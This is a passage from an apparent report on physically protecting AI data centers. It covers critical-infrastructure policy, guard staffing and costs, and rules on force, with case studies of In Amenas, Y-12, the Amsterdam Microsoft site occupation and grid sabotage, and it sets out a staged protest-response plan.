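- The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a sector for the whole AI industry, including models and specialized hardware, also under CISA. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the choice of a lead agency could be contentious, because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.
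- A bill by Representative Suhas Subramanyam, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026), would give CISA 180 days to identify which data centers to treat as critical infrastructure and to send Congress a strategy for defending them. It singles out overhead power lines and substations for attention.

Subramanyam introduced the bill in May and promoted it again in September as part of a four-bill package. In November CISA was still working with 16 sectors, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Taps Brian Mazanec to Lead Infrastructure Security Division*.

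Supporters of a new sector argue that because Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63% of the American data-center market, an attack on one of them could disrupt hospitals and banks. Others doubt that the label would do much. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that if CISA loses capacity while data centers grow more important, "policymakers trade substance for ceremony."

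A designation would probably improve information more than protection. Owners have no general duty to report break-ins, so the authorities and the public hear about few of them. A reporting rule would give every owner better evidence for its threat statement. None of these proposals would provide federal guards for private sites, and local police would still respond to alarms at their current speed.

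### How many people a position takes

Guards are expensive because somebody has to be on duty at night and on holidays. Staffing one position around the clock takes 24 × 7 = 168 hours a week. A guard on a 40-hour week who loses 20% of it to leave and training is on duty for 32 hours, so each position takes 168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 people. Ten positions take 52.5, so the site would need to hire 53. The ten positions might be two at the gate, two in the control room, two on patrol and four ready to respond.

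The cost depends mostly on local wages. In the table, $8,000 and $30,000 are illustrative annual costs per guard in a poorer and a middle-income country. The $130,000 is FPS's annual spending on contract guards, nearly $1.7 billion, divided by its 13,000 guards, so it includes the contractors' overheads and profit.

| Annual cost per guard | 10 positions (53 people) | 30 positions (158 people) |
|---|---|---|
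| $8,000 | $0.4 million | $1.3 million |
| $30,000 | $1.6 million | $4.7 million |
| $130,000 | $6.9 million | $20.5 million |

The hypothetical site near the capital holds at least $320 million of GPU racks. At $8,000 a guard, doubling everyone's pay would cost about $424,000 a year, less than the price of two compute trays. Saving money on guards' wages in such a place is a poor bargain, because guards who can't live on their pay are easier to bribe and quicker to leave.

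Thirty guards on duty would be a more serious defense against the armed group of twelve in the threat statement. They would need weapons, training and a license to carry arms, none of which the table includes, and many governments would refuse to allow a private force of that size.

A force of 53 also leaves no reserve for periods of unrest. If the owner doubles the ten positions, the guards have to cover 3,360 hours a week, or 63 hours each with all leave cancelled. People can keep that up for a week or two. For a longer crisis, the owner needs an advance contract for extra guards with a company whose other clients won't all need them at the same time.

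### When guards may use force

Most of the international rules on force were first written for police. The UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) apply to police officers and to soldiers doing police work. Officers should try nonviolent means first and use no more force than the threat requires. They may use firearms against people only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who poses such a danger or prevent their escape. Even then, milder means must be insufficient, and officers may kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

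The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers (2010) sets a similar rule for private guards, without the provisions on arrest and escape. Companies sign up to it, and an association in Geneva certifies its members, monitors them and handles complaints. The association can expel a company but can't prosecute anyone. An owner should therefore require membership in the contract and check it each year.

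The Montreux Document (2008), an initiative of Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), covers private security companies in armed conflict. It restates the existing legal duties of the states that hire these companies, the states where they operate and the states where they are based, and it lists good practices. Private guards are normally civilians, whom soldiers may not attack, but civilians lose that protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC considers guards who defend a military target against enemy forces to be taking part, but not guards who drive off looters. This could matter at a data center, given Iran's claim that Amazon's site in Bahrain supported the US military. If a site does run military work, private guards should not be used to defend it against an army.

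Host-state soldiers need a different kind of agreement. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights (2000), which the American and British governments drew up with oil and mining companies and human-rights groups, cover companies that depend on local forces. Under the principles, a company should ask the host to keep people credibly accused of abuses away from the site, press for any force to be proportionate, report abuses, and monitor how soldiers use any equipment it gives them. The principles don't bind an army that hasn't agreed to them, so the owner should write them into the custody agreement while the host still wants the investment.

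None of these four documents is a treaty. Whether a guard goes to prison for a shooting depends on the law of the country where it happened, and most countries don't let anyone kill to protect property alone. Force must be proportionate to the harm it prevents, and a thief's life legally counts for more than a machine. Texas, however, allows deadly force against some thefts at night. American guards at nuclear weapons sites may also shoot to prevent the theft of bomb-grade material, because a bomb made from it could destroy a city.

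An AI company might argue that the weights of a dangerous model deserve the same treatment as nuclear material. The argument has some force if the model could help someone build a biological weapon, but the ordinary law of self-defense requires an imminent threat to somebody's life, and a thief running to a van with a disk doesn't pose one. Nuclear guards have their power because the government wrote a specific rule for them, and no comparable rule seems to exist for model weights.

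The rules are simpler for chips. A guard may block or follow a thief carrying a tray, order the thief to stop and, in many places, detain the thief for the police. The guard may shoot if the thief is about to shoot a colleague, but not to stop the thief from escaping with $300,000 of equipment. Guns therefore mainly protect the staff, and they improve the chance of stopping thieves less than an owner might expect. Money spent on a gate that traps the thieves' van, or on a camera that reads its license plate, does more to keep or recover the trays and is safer for everyone.

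### Relying on the army at In Amenas

On January 16, 2013, Islamist militants attacked the In Amenas gas plant in the Algerian Sahara, near the Libyan border. The Norwegian oil company Statoil, now called Equinor, ran the plant jointly with BP and the Algerian state company Sonatrach. About 40 workers died, five of them Statoil employees, in a four-day siege that ended when Algerian forces stormed the plant, according to Reuters' *Statoil reveals chronic weak security at Algerian plant before deadly attack* (2013).

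Many owners in unstable countries would choose the plant's security arrangement. The army was responsible for security outside, and a company hired by Sonatrach looked after the inside, according to the company history site Equinor Industriminne. The plant stood in a military zone near a camp of the gendarmerie, the military police. But the private guards were unarmed, and the militants took control within 15 minutes, BBC News' *Algerian gas plant siege* reports.

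Statoil's inquiry found that the army neither detected the attackers on their way to the plant nor stopped them (Equinor, 2013). The plant's barriers could not withstand or delay an attack on that scale, because the design assumed that the army's protection would work. Neither Statoil nor the joint venture had imagined a large armed force reaching the plant. The inquiry concluded that they could not have prevented the attack, but that there was reason to question how far they relied on the army.

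Statoil had an interest in finding that it could not have prevented the disaster, but its inquiry is more believable than a simple defense because it also found that the company had missed several warning signs. Algeria's government investigated too, and blamed the private security firms, according to the NZ Herald. Both inquiries can be right about the failures they describe, since the outer and inner layers of security both failed.

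The army had enough force to defeat the militants, which no company could have provided. It killed 29 and captured three, according to Fox News' *Norwegian report questions military security at Algeria gas facility*. But it neither warned of the attack nor delayed the attackers, and the companies had no say in when or how the army's assault took place, although their employees were among the hostages. Fox News attributes up to 40 of the deaths to the army's raid, while Statoil's chairman stressed that the terrorists alone were responsible.

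An AI company with soldiers outside its fence should still prepare the site for an attack they fail to stop. Besides barriers, the site needs a refuge that staff can lock from inside and a direct line to the army post. Staff should rehearse with the soldiers, who may otherwise mistake a technician for an intruder. A data center, where the night shift may be a dozen people, is easier to evacuate early after a warning than a gas plant with hundreds.

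Security at Algerian plants improved afterwards, according to Equinor's *Situation on Krechba plant in Algeria clarified*, which describes a later attack on another gas plant. Attackers fired explosives at the Krechba plant, hit it three times and left. None of the 600 or so employees were harmed. The attack is a weak test of the improvements because the attackers did not try to get in.

### The break-in at Y-12

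In Amenas had too little protection inside the fence, but the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, had a great deal and planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Early on July 28 that year, three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building where the site keeps its highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and hammered on its wall.

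The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the alarms worked when protesters broke in, but the guards responded badly. They knew at once that several alarms had gone off, yet nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One officer checked with a movable camera, which the rules forbade for this purpose, and missed the protesters although they were in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard hammering took it for maintenance. The first officer to drive up stayed in his vehicle on the phone and noticed the protesters only when they walked over to surrender.

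Management had made these mistakes more likely. A fixed camera that covered the spot had been broken for about six months, because Y-12 did not rate cameras as critical equipment. Frequent false alarms may have made guards complacent. After being ordered to plan for lower spending, the security contractor had ended nightly patrols inside the site and was preparing to cut 70 jobs, enough to staff about 13 posts at 5.25 people per post. One contractor ran the cameras and alarms and another ran the guards, so nobody below the government was responsible for making them work together.

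Y-12 often sent guards to check alarms in person when equipment was out of order. That can work for a night or two, but a data center that replaces a broken camera with a permanent guard post needs 5.25 people to staff it, or around $680,000 a year at the American rate. It is better to repair cameras within a day and tell each shift which ones are out, which nobody did at Y-12.

Three kinds of test might have found these faults. An inspection checks records, equipment and posts. In an exercise, guards practice against a mock attack that they know is coming. In a covert test, an inspector plays an intruder or a smuggler without the guards knowing. Y-12 had excellent results from many inspections, but the quarterly reports that Washington relied on drew on the contractors' self-assessments. Equipment tests checked whether a device was sending a signal, but not whether all its features worked.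 An outside review in May 2012 covered only the alarm system, and correctly found that it had a high probability of detecting intruders.

A month after the break-in, inspectors came to test the guards, and on August 29 one of them found a copy of the next day's written test in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle. Managers had given the questions and answers to captains, lieutenants and ordinary officers, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). The contractor's staff denied intending to cheat, but the Inspector General found this hard to believe. The inspectors had emailed the test to the contractor for comments because the government's officials on site did not know enough to review it. An official of the main contractor said he had handled inspection material in a similar way at another high-security site, so other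 good scores may deserve some doubt.

An owner who wants honest results should have someone outside the guard company write the test, and the company should not see it before the guards do. Someone on the owner's staff also has to understand guarding well enough to judge it.

### Covert tests of federal guards

GAO investigators tested FPS contract guards by carrying a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into 14 federal buildings. The guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests. GAO cautions that it did not choose the buildings at random, so the result isn't a national rate. But guards also failed about half of the 488 FPS tests from 2020 to 2023 that GAO judged usable. In an earlier round of GAO tests, reported in 2010, guards found prohibited items in 18 of 53 tests, which suggests some improvement since then if the tests were equally hard.

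Replacing contractors with police wouldn't necessarily help. In 2026, investigators took a multi-tool with a prohibited blade into 30 medical centers of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has its own police, and staff missed it every time, according to Government Executive (2026). Only two of the buildings had metal detectors. One was not in use, and officers ignored the other when it went off. The 30 misses therefore mostly reflect missing equipment, since training can't enable guards to see what is inside a closed bag. Investigators also got into areas closed to the public, such as offices and a blood-draw lab, at eight of 16 sites.

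FPS learned less from its failed tests than it could have. It recorded the cause as "human factor" in more than 80% of them, even where the notes described faulty equipment or a careless second search, and that label is too vague for a manager to act on. In 2025 the House voted 402–0 for a bill that would require FPS to collect its test results in a standard way and require contractors to retrain guards who fail (Government Executive, 2025).

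The guards also found more than 750,000 prohibited items in those four years. Nobody knows how many they missed, so their detection rate can't be calculated from this figure.

Data-center owners can use the same method, but they should also test security on the way out. An employee could try to leave with a dummy compute tray, follow a colleague through a door without using a badge, or stand in the hall without an escort and time how long it takes someone to ask why. Control-room staff need testing too. In the earlier example, alarms at the fence and the building door gave a 0.98 chance of interrupting thieves. Suppose the person on watch ignores half of the alarms that a careful person would act on. The chance falls to 0.67 if the lapses are independent, and to 0.49 if the same lapse covers both alarms, as it would if the person were asleep.

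It takes many tests to show that guards are reliable. If they pass ten out of ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 passes in a row, which is more than a year of weekly tests, and some of the guards will have left by then.

Bag-search tests also measure a different skill from facing a gunman. FPS contract guards, from the same workforce that missed half of the test items, stopped a shooting at a federal building in Dallas in 2019, another at a Social Security office in 2021, and an armed attempt to break into an FBI office in Cincinnati in 2022. Guards with perfect search scores might still run from an armed group, and no exercise can reproduce the fear of being killed.

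Covert tests of armed guards are also dangerous, especially in a tense city, where guards could shoot a pretend intruder or the test could set off a real police operation. Someone in the control room has to know about the test and be able to stop it. On days of unrest, the owner should run announced exercises without weapons instead.

Loyalty is harder to test than alertness. An owner can't recreate a coup to see which guards stay, and offering them fake bribes would damage their trust. Attendance records are more useful. If half the shift didn't come to work during the last riot, the owner should assume the same will happen in the next one, and find out whether the guards were afraid, unpaid or unable to get through the roadblocks.

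## Crowds at the gate

Guards can stop a handful of intruders, but a crowd may outnumber them thirty to one, and most of the people in it are breaking no law. The owner has to keep out the few who want to break in without treating everyone else as a threat. Crowds have also attacked unfenced AI hardware, such as driverless taxis. A protest at a fixed site is easier to prepare for, because it usually has a date, a route and organizers the owner can contact. A building site in Amsterdam shows how much preparation helps in a city where the police respond.

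### The Microsoft site in Amsterdam

The British developer Pure Data Centres is building three 85-meter towers near Amsterdam's Sloterdijk station, with 78 megawatts of data halls and Microsoft as the only tenant. The site's private substation was working before tower construction began, according to ITPro's *Pure DC’s announces 'Europe’s largest standalone hyperscale data center lease' in Amsterdam*. In 2026 the site therefore had live high-voltage equipment, scaffolding and a crane, but presumably no servers.

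Activists reached the site twice that summer. Dozens of people occupied and blocked it, and members of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion threw dozens of balloons over the fence at night in June or July (accounts differ). The balloons held an acidic mixture meant to eat into the concrete and rust the steel inside it. No damage was confirmed. The developer said the foundation was undamaged and work had continued, according to 24tv.ua's *Нападение на центр обработки данных Microsoft*. CNews' *Стройплощадку дата-центра Microsoft закидали «бомбочками» с кислотой, чтобы ускорить коррозию арматуры* reports that the company and the emergency services confirmed that balloons had landed but not what they contained.

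On Friday, November 6, two groups called people to the site. The climate organization Fossielvrij NL planned a rally outside the fence, and the direct-action group Geef Tegengas ("push back") wanted to stop the building work. Police stopped marchers on the way and found an angle grinder and climbing gear, according to Nieuws.nl's *Politie houdt 150 tot 200 demonstranten aan bij datacentrum*. By 11:00 police had surrounded the Geef Tegengas march on a nearby road. At about 11:15 Mayor Femke Halsema banned the demonstration, and marchers then tried to break through the police line, according to Nieuws.nl's *Actievoerders proberen bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum*.

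Accounts differ on what happened next. Police say they told the marchers to give up their tools and then let them continue to the rally, according to a news agency report in onvista's *Protest gegen Microsoft-Rechenzentrum in Amsterdam* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Around 200 people detained during protest against Microsoft center in Amsterdam* says the marchers never handed the tools over. An eyewitness wrote in a post included in European Pravda's report of the same day that police let the group go and it stormed the site.

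The fence delayed the activists only briefly. They climbed it with ladders they had brought and cut a hole in it, according to Metro's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026), and some got in from the rear. They climbed the scaffolding and the crane and hung a banner. Nobody was working there that day, according to Metro, though Geef Tegengas claimed to have stopped the work. News reports mention no private guards. Police used batons and pepper spray to control about 30 people still outside the fence, and riot units later cleared those inside who refused to leave. One officer was slightly hurt. The police admitted that they had tried and failed to prevent the occupation, according to HotNews.ro's *Activiștii au invadat șantierul unui centru de date Microsoft din Amsterdam* (2026).

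Police first estimated 150 to 200 arrests. Hart van Nederland's *Alle 218 aangehouden demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* puts the final count at 218 and reports that everyone was free by Saturday. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* places the arrests at a second protest a week after the break-in, but the Dutch reports put the break-in and the arrests on the same Friday.

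The reporter on the scene saw the hole in the fence and graffiti on the concrete foundations. Police alleged vandalism and found items that probably came from the site on some of the people they arrested. The data center is filing complaints of trespass, vandalism and burglary. In the first reports, neither the police nor the owner estimated the cost of the damage, and nobody reported harm to the substation.

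The threat statement for the invented site near the capital assumed 300 protesters, of whom 20 would try to get in. The Amsterdam break-in suggests that 20 is much too low. Origo's *Több százan törtek be a Microsoft építkezésére* (2026) reports that Reuters counted about 100 people inside, while the organizers claimed about 500. The 218 arrests for trespass suggest that Reuters' figure was also too low. An owner planning for a protest by a determined group should assume that 200 people may get in, with ladders and power tools.

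### The protesters' case and their rights

Geef Tegengas argues that data centers, besides carrying email and hospital records, extend a few companies' control over everybody's data. It says Microsoft stores data for the Israeli army and for ICE, the American immigration agency, and that the towers will take space and grid connections from new homes during a housing shortage. "We don't want it to be built. Nobody needs it," Nathan Timmer of the group said, in NDTV's *Protesters Climb Crane, Set Off Flares At Microsoft Data Centre Site* (2026). Fossielvrij wants a pause while people decide democratically what AI should be used for. Stop Dirty Data Centres, the wider European coalition behind that weekend's rallies, says it wants to suspend large new sites until the rules are stricter, but not to close existing ones, according to CNews' *Арестованы почти 200 человек, в знак протеста прорвавшихся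 на площадку ЦОДа Microsoft*.

The protesters' most repeated claim is that the site will use as much electricity as all of Amsterdam's households. According to Africanews' *Netherlands* (2026), nobody has independently established this. At the efficiency target in ITPro's report, cooling and other needs would add about 20% to the 78 megawatts, for a total of 94 megawatts, or 820 gigawatt-hours a year if the site ran nonstop at full load. That would supply 410,000 households, assuming each uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Amsterdam has roughly half a million, so the claim looks somewhat high but has the right order of magnitude.

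Critics also say the developer split the project into three towers to get around a limit on large data centers. ServerNews' *Более сотни протестующих проникли на стройплощадку ЦОД Microsoft в Амстердаме* reports that the project won approval before the national restrictions of 2022 and is below their size threshold. EenVandaag's *Protest tegen 'stroomslurpend' Microsoft-datacenter, maar kunnen we zonder?* reports that the industry's trade association condemned the occupation as violent and said payments, health care and schools depend on data centers.

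An owner can respect the right to say all this without agreeing with it. The European Convention on Human Rights protects peaceful assembly, and peaceful people keep that protection when others near them turn violent. The Convention gives nobody an automatic right to enter private land. Amsterdam had more than 1,600 demonstrations in 2023 and almost never banned one, according to the Dutch police briefing *Q&A Blokkade A10 30 december 2023* (2023). After an earlier occupation at the city's university, Halsema said that people who had forced their way in and wrecked a building were no longer demonstrating (quoted in Security Management's *Halsema staat achter optreden politie*).

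### When a gathering turns to breaking in

The British psychologists Stephen Reicher and Clifford Stott have spent decades arguing against the theory that people in a crowd lose their reason and follow whoever is most violent. The French writer Gustave Le Bon popularized this theory in 1895. If it were true, the police would be right to treat any crowd as dangerous.

Reicher studied a 1980 riot in Bristol that began after police raided a café. In *The St. Pauls' Riot* (1984), he found that the crowd attacked the police and drove them out of the neighborhood but did not chase them beyond it, and mostly spared homes and locally owned shops. People who had lost their reason would not have chosen their targets so consistently. Reicher concluded that the rioters were acting on a shared idea of who belonged in the neighborhood.

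He and Stott later explained how a mostly peaceful gathering can become violent. At first it contains several groups with different ideas of what is acceptable. The police see one dangerous mass, so they surround or charge all of it. People who came only to hold a sign find this unjust and begin to feel that they are on the same side as the militants. The militants now have supporters around them instead of critics, and the larger group feels strong enough to resist, which confirms the police's belief that the whole crowd was dangerous.

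The 2004 European Championship in Portugal provided a partial test. The police force in the main host cities kept riot units out of sight and sent officers in ordinary uniform to mix with fans. Stott, Adang and colleagues found in *Tackling Football Hooliganism* (2008) that the serious disorder among England fans happened in the resort of Albufeira, where a different force was in charge and had not adopted this approach. The study was observational, and a beach resort at night differs from a match city in other ways, but the result is what the theory predicts.

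Planners can easily make the mistake of grouping protesters with attackers. A security vendor's list in Security on Screen's *Data Centre Threat Report March 2026* (2026) names Friends of the Earth and Global Justice Now alongside hostile states and terrorists. Even if each entry has its own rating, a guard who has studied that table may see a pensioner with a placard as an enemy. If five people in a crowd of 300 have bolt cutters and guards respond by closing the road and photographing everyone, they give the other 295 a reason to side with the five.

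The research is less useful for dealing with people who arrive with ladders, because they have already decided to enter. Gentle treatment wouldn't have changed Geef Tegengas's plan. However, the two groups in Amsterdam stayed separate. About 100 supporters watched from outside, and the coalition's members stayed behind the fence line even after the ban and the use of batons, so the police could concentrate on a few hundred people instead of everyone. Nobody can say how much the police contributed to this separation, since Fossielvrij had planned a lawful rally from the start.

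Police can lose control of a city within a day, as they did in Nepal in 2025. On September 8, they fired on young people protesting against corruption and a ban on social media, and 19 people died, most of them in Kathmandu. The next day crowds burned the parliament, the Supreme Court and Singha Durbar, the complex that houses much of the government. The prime minister resigned, and the army took over the streets that night. For most of that day, anyone guarding a building near the ministries could expect no help. Because unrest can spread this fast, a site that waits to prepare until a crowd is at its own gate will be too late. A death at a protest anywhere in the country should be enough to raise the alert.

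### A plan by stages

The plan should tie each step to an event that the shift leader can recognize without calling headquarters.

| Stage | Trigger | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact | Someone announces a protest, or a local dispute about the site begins | Talk to organizers and police; agree on a place to protest |
| 2. Clear the ground | Two days before the date, or a death at a protest elsewhere | Remove tools, ladders and fuel |
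| 3. Send staff home | Police report people with tools, or the roads may soon close | Keep a small crew of volunteers |
| 4. Lock the halls | The crowd reaches the fence | Run the site from another location |
| 5. Give up the outer ground | More people get in than the guards can lead out | Guards withdraw to the building |
| 6. Search and count | The police return the site and everyone has left | Inspect, repair, restart by area |

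**Contact.** One named person should call the organizers, give them a direct number, and ask how many people they expect, what route they will take, and whether other groups are coming. A group planning an occupation won't admit it on the phone, but its public appeals and past actions often show what it wants. The police need to know where the site's transformers and emergency entrances are, and the owner needs to know which officer will be in command.

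The protest area should be within sight of the gate, or the organizers will refuse it. It should also be across the road from the fence and clear of the fire engines' route. The rally will draw everyone's attention to the front, so a patrol and a working camera should cover the rear, where some of the Amsterdam activists got in.

**Clearing the ground.** Staff should lock away ladders, cutting tools, gas bottles, pallets and loose scaffolding tubes, and move vehicles off the site. Diesel for the generators has to stay, so staff should lock the valves. These steps also help against arsonists who come at night. On a building site, the contractor should block the foot of the crane's ladder and board up the scaffolding, because a fall is the most likely way for a protester to die there. Someone should photograph and list whatever stays outside so the owner can later identify stolen items.

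**Sending staff home.** Staff who leave late have to pass through the crowd, and a car pushing through people can start violence. If the march will arrive at 2 p.m. and the trip home takes an hour, the last bus should leave by noon. Staff sent home should get full pay so that nobody tries to come in for the wages. The hypothetical site might keep two control-room operators, two technicians and its guards, with two days' food in the staff refuge.

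**Locking the halls.** The operator can lock the halls during a protest and leave failed machines until it is over. If two of the site's 1,152 compute trays failed each day, only about 0.5% would be out of service after three days. Technicians should stay on site in case of a coolant leak, and exit doors must still open from inside. The remote connection must be set up beforehand and require the same approvals as on any other day, so that it doesn't give someone trying to steal model weights an easier way in. The operator should also decide in advance when to save the work and shut down, such as when there is smoke in a hall, coolant pressure is falling, or contact has been lost for half an hour.

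**Giving up the outer ground.** If two guards need ten minutes to lead out one person who doesn't resist, ten guards would need more than seven hours to remove 218 people, even if nobody climbed back in. The rules on force don't allow guards to beat people off a parking lot, so guards should withdraw to the building early. They should leave a gate open so that people can leave voluntarily, as some of the occupiers in Amsterdam did.

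Transformers can kill trespassers, so they need their own inner fence, warning signs in the local language and a loudspeaker. If someone gets past that fence, the control room should disconnect the equipment, even if that shuts down the data halls. If people try to break through the building door, the crew should tell the police that staff are in danger, instead of reporting a trespass. If the police say nobody is coming, the crew should leave by the far side while it still can.

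**Searching and counting.** Guards should first look for people, since someone may be hurt or asleep on the scaffolding. They should then search for anything left behind and photograph damage before anyone cleans it up. An engineer should check the crane and scaffolding before a worker climbs them, and a technician should check outdoor cables, air intakes and coolant pipes. If the logs and seals show that no hall door opened, staff don't need to count the trays. If a door did open, they need to do a full inventory, as they would after any visit by strangers. They must close the hole in the fence the same evening because several hundred people know where it is.

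### What heavy guarding costs

After protesters occupy a site, its owner may want a higher wall, guard dogs, and files on local activists. No study seems to have measured how these measures affect a data center's standing with its neighbors, but there are reasons to expect harm. Amnesty International (2026) warns that police visits to the homes of peaceful protesters in the Netherlands can discourage people from protesting. Amnesty International (2023) argued that Dutch authorities see protest mainly as a risk, although they have a duty to make it possible. A company that films everyone at the gate and passes the pictures to the police is open to the same criticism. In a country with a brutal police force, it may also put people in danger.

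Losing the neighbors' support can cost much more than repairing a damaged fence. The occupation in Amsterdam was over within a day, but Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American data-center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by the research project Data Center Watch. In an unstable city, neighbors also matter because they are often the first to hear that a crowd is gathering.

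Some of the neighbors' demands are easy to meet. One demonstrator told EenVandaag that he came because nobody could find out how much power and water such a center uses. The owner could publish those figures without helping an attacker, who can already see the size of the substation from the street. Jobs are harder to offer. Pure Data Centres promises around 80 permanent jobs, including guards, for an investment of more than €1 billion. "There are zero benefits for the neighbourhood," said an opponent of another Amsterdam data center, quoted by DutchNews.nl (2026).

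Figures on water use and offers of jobs won't satisfy people who object to Microsoft's work for the Israeli army. They want the site's owner to refuse certain customers, and few owners will let protesters decide that.

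## Protecting power, cooling, cables and contractors

The activists in Amsterdam had to climb a fence to reach the building site, but a working data center depends on electricity, water, data and spare parts from places outside its fence, which other people own and guard. The owner's guards have no authority at a utility's substation, and the owner may not hear about a break-in there.

### What arrives from outside

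The table covers the invented 20-megawatt site near the capital and assumes that its generators have 48 hours of fuel. The transformer times come from the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*, which also reports that some orders took well over 20 months. The cable repair time comes from Berlin, and the other figures are illustrative.

| What the site needs | Usual owner | How long the site runs without it | Time to repair or replace |
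|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines and cables | Utility | 48 hours | About 4 days |
| Large transformers | Utility or site | 48 hours | 5 to 16 months in 2010 |
| Generator fuel | Site's tanks, supplier's trucks | Indefinitely while the grid works | A day if roads are open |
| Water | City utility or cooperative | A day from a tank, longer with a closed loop | Days |
| Chillers, pumps and radiators | Site | Minutes | Months for large units |
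| Fiber-optic lines | Telecom companies | Machines run, but remote users lose them | Hours to days |
| Parts in suppliers' yards | Contractors | Until a part with no spare fails | Weeks to months |

At full load, the site's generators would burn about 130,000 liters of diesel a day, or four tanker truckloads. A gigawatt site would need 200 truckloads a day, so it can't rely on deliveries for long.

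Trucks are even less practical for supplying water. According to the American Security Project, a medium-sized data center's cooling system uses about 110 million gallons a year. That is 1.1 million liters, or more than 35 truckloads, a day. Most of the water systems that serve big data-center clusters are small public utilities with few IT staff. In 2023, hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards forced a small utility in Pennsylvania to operate manually. A site that cools its racks with warm liquid and outdoor radiators uses far less water and mostly avoids relying on such utilities.

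A cooling failure leaves the least time to react. If the site has 100 cubic meters of coolant and can no longer get rid of its heat, the liquid warms by 10 °C in about three and a half minutes. A tank holding another 1,000 cubic meters would add 35 minutes if the pumps still run, which is long enough to save the work and shut down properly.

An owner may pay for equipment without controlling it. An executive at a data center in Mesa, Arizona, says his company paid for all its transmission, according to ABC15's *Who pays as U.S. data center boom puts pressure*. The local utility, Salt River Project, is building lines for ten new data-center customers, according to KJZZ's *Arizona utilities scramble to keep up* (2026). The best time for an owner to ask about walls, spare parts and a direct call when an alarm sounds is before it signs a contract to pay for such equipment.

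### The Metcalf shooting

On April 16, 2013, attackers fired at the Metcalf substation in California for almost 20 minutes, disabled 17 transformers that supply Silicon Valley, and escaped. The damage cost more than $15 million, according to ASIS International's *The Power of Physical Security* (2015). Grid operators rerouted power around the substation, and no customers lost power, according to staff of the California Public Utilities Commission.

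Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns the Metcalf substation, announced that it would spend $100 million over three years on substation security. Utility Dive reports that thieves still got into Metcalf in 2014. In March 2014 the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC, the body that writes reliability rules for the North American grid, to write a physical security standard. FERC approved the standard, CIP-014, that November.

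NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), a draft of the latest revision of the standard, requires owners of transmission equipment to check every 36 months for substations whose loss could destabilize the wider grid, and to protect them. A substation that serves one large customer, such as a data center, may not qualify for protection even if the customer would have to close without it.

Mike Mabee, who runs a website on grid security, told Marketplace (2023) that continued attacks showed the standard had not been effective. But attacks on substations that the standard doesn't cover can't show whether it works for those it does. NERC did find that companies assessed their risks inconsistently when applying the standard, and its board adopted a revision in June 2026, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator. NERC asked for approval in July.

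Rerouting kept power flowing to Silicon Valley, but it works only if the rest of the grid has spare capacity. KJZZ reports that Arizona's two largest utilities had reserves of about 10% at their summer 2026 peaks, below their targets of 15% and 16%. These figures measure power supply, not the capacity of particular lines, but they suggest that data centers are using up some of the slack that would help after an attack.

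On June 21, 2026, a man allegedly broke into a Mesa substation that powers a nearby data center and caused an explosion and fire. The damage came to $148,000, and his trial is due in March 2027, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*. The utility reported no outages. The man was badly burned and called 911 himself, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026). News reports don't mention a substation alarm, so the utility may have learned of the intruder only because he was hurt.

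### The Berlin blackout

On January 3, 2026, arsonists in southwest Berlin burned cables near the Lichterfelde gas power plant and cut off 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses. The fire damaged or destroyed five high-voltage and ten medium-voltage cables, according to heise online's *Vulkangruppe claims responsibility for Berlin power outage*. About 10,000 households had power again within a day, but most waited until January 7. A data center there with 48 hours of generator fuel would have lost power on January 5 unless it was reconnected early or could get more diesel. Owners should ask their utility how early they would be reconnected after an outage.

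A far-left network called the Volcano Group (Vulkangruppe) claimed responsibility for the attack, which hit a gas plant's cables and affected thousands of homes. The group named its targets as "the fossil fuel economy" and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. It argued that expanding AI infrastructure would damage the environment and help authoritarian governments, and it called on others to sabotage data centers and the chip industry. AI was one grievance among many, as the same appeal also listed airlines, carmakers, villas and golf courses.

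Police considered the claim credible, according to DW's *Berlin blackout* (2026). People claiming to be members of the original 2011 group later disowned the attack, but nobody could verify their identities either. Exact authorship matters little for a threat statement, because someone willing to burn cables has publicly listed data centers as targets. A data center can also lose power in an attack aimed at somebody else.

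Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, and OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, expected a fiercer national debate on protecting infrastructure. Berlin's energy senator, Franziska Giffey, wanted security to take priority over publishing information because she thought the attackers had probably used public data. The group said the cables were not publicly documented, and if so, secrecy alone would not have protected them.

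In September, suspected saboteurs struck two German substations on the same day. Five generating units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts went offline, but there was no general blackout, and the units' owner expected them back within days, according to ABC News' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026).

### Attackers who move on to the suppliers

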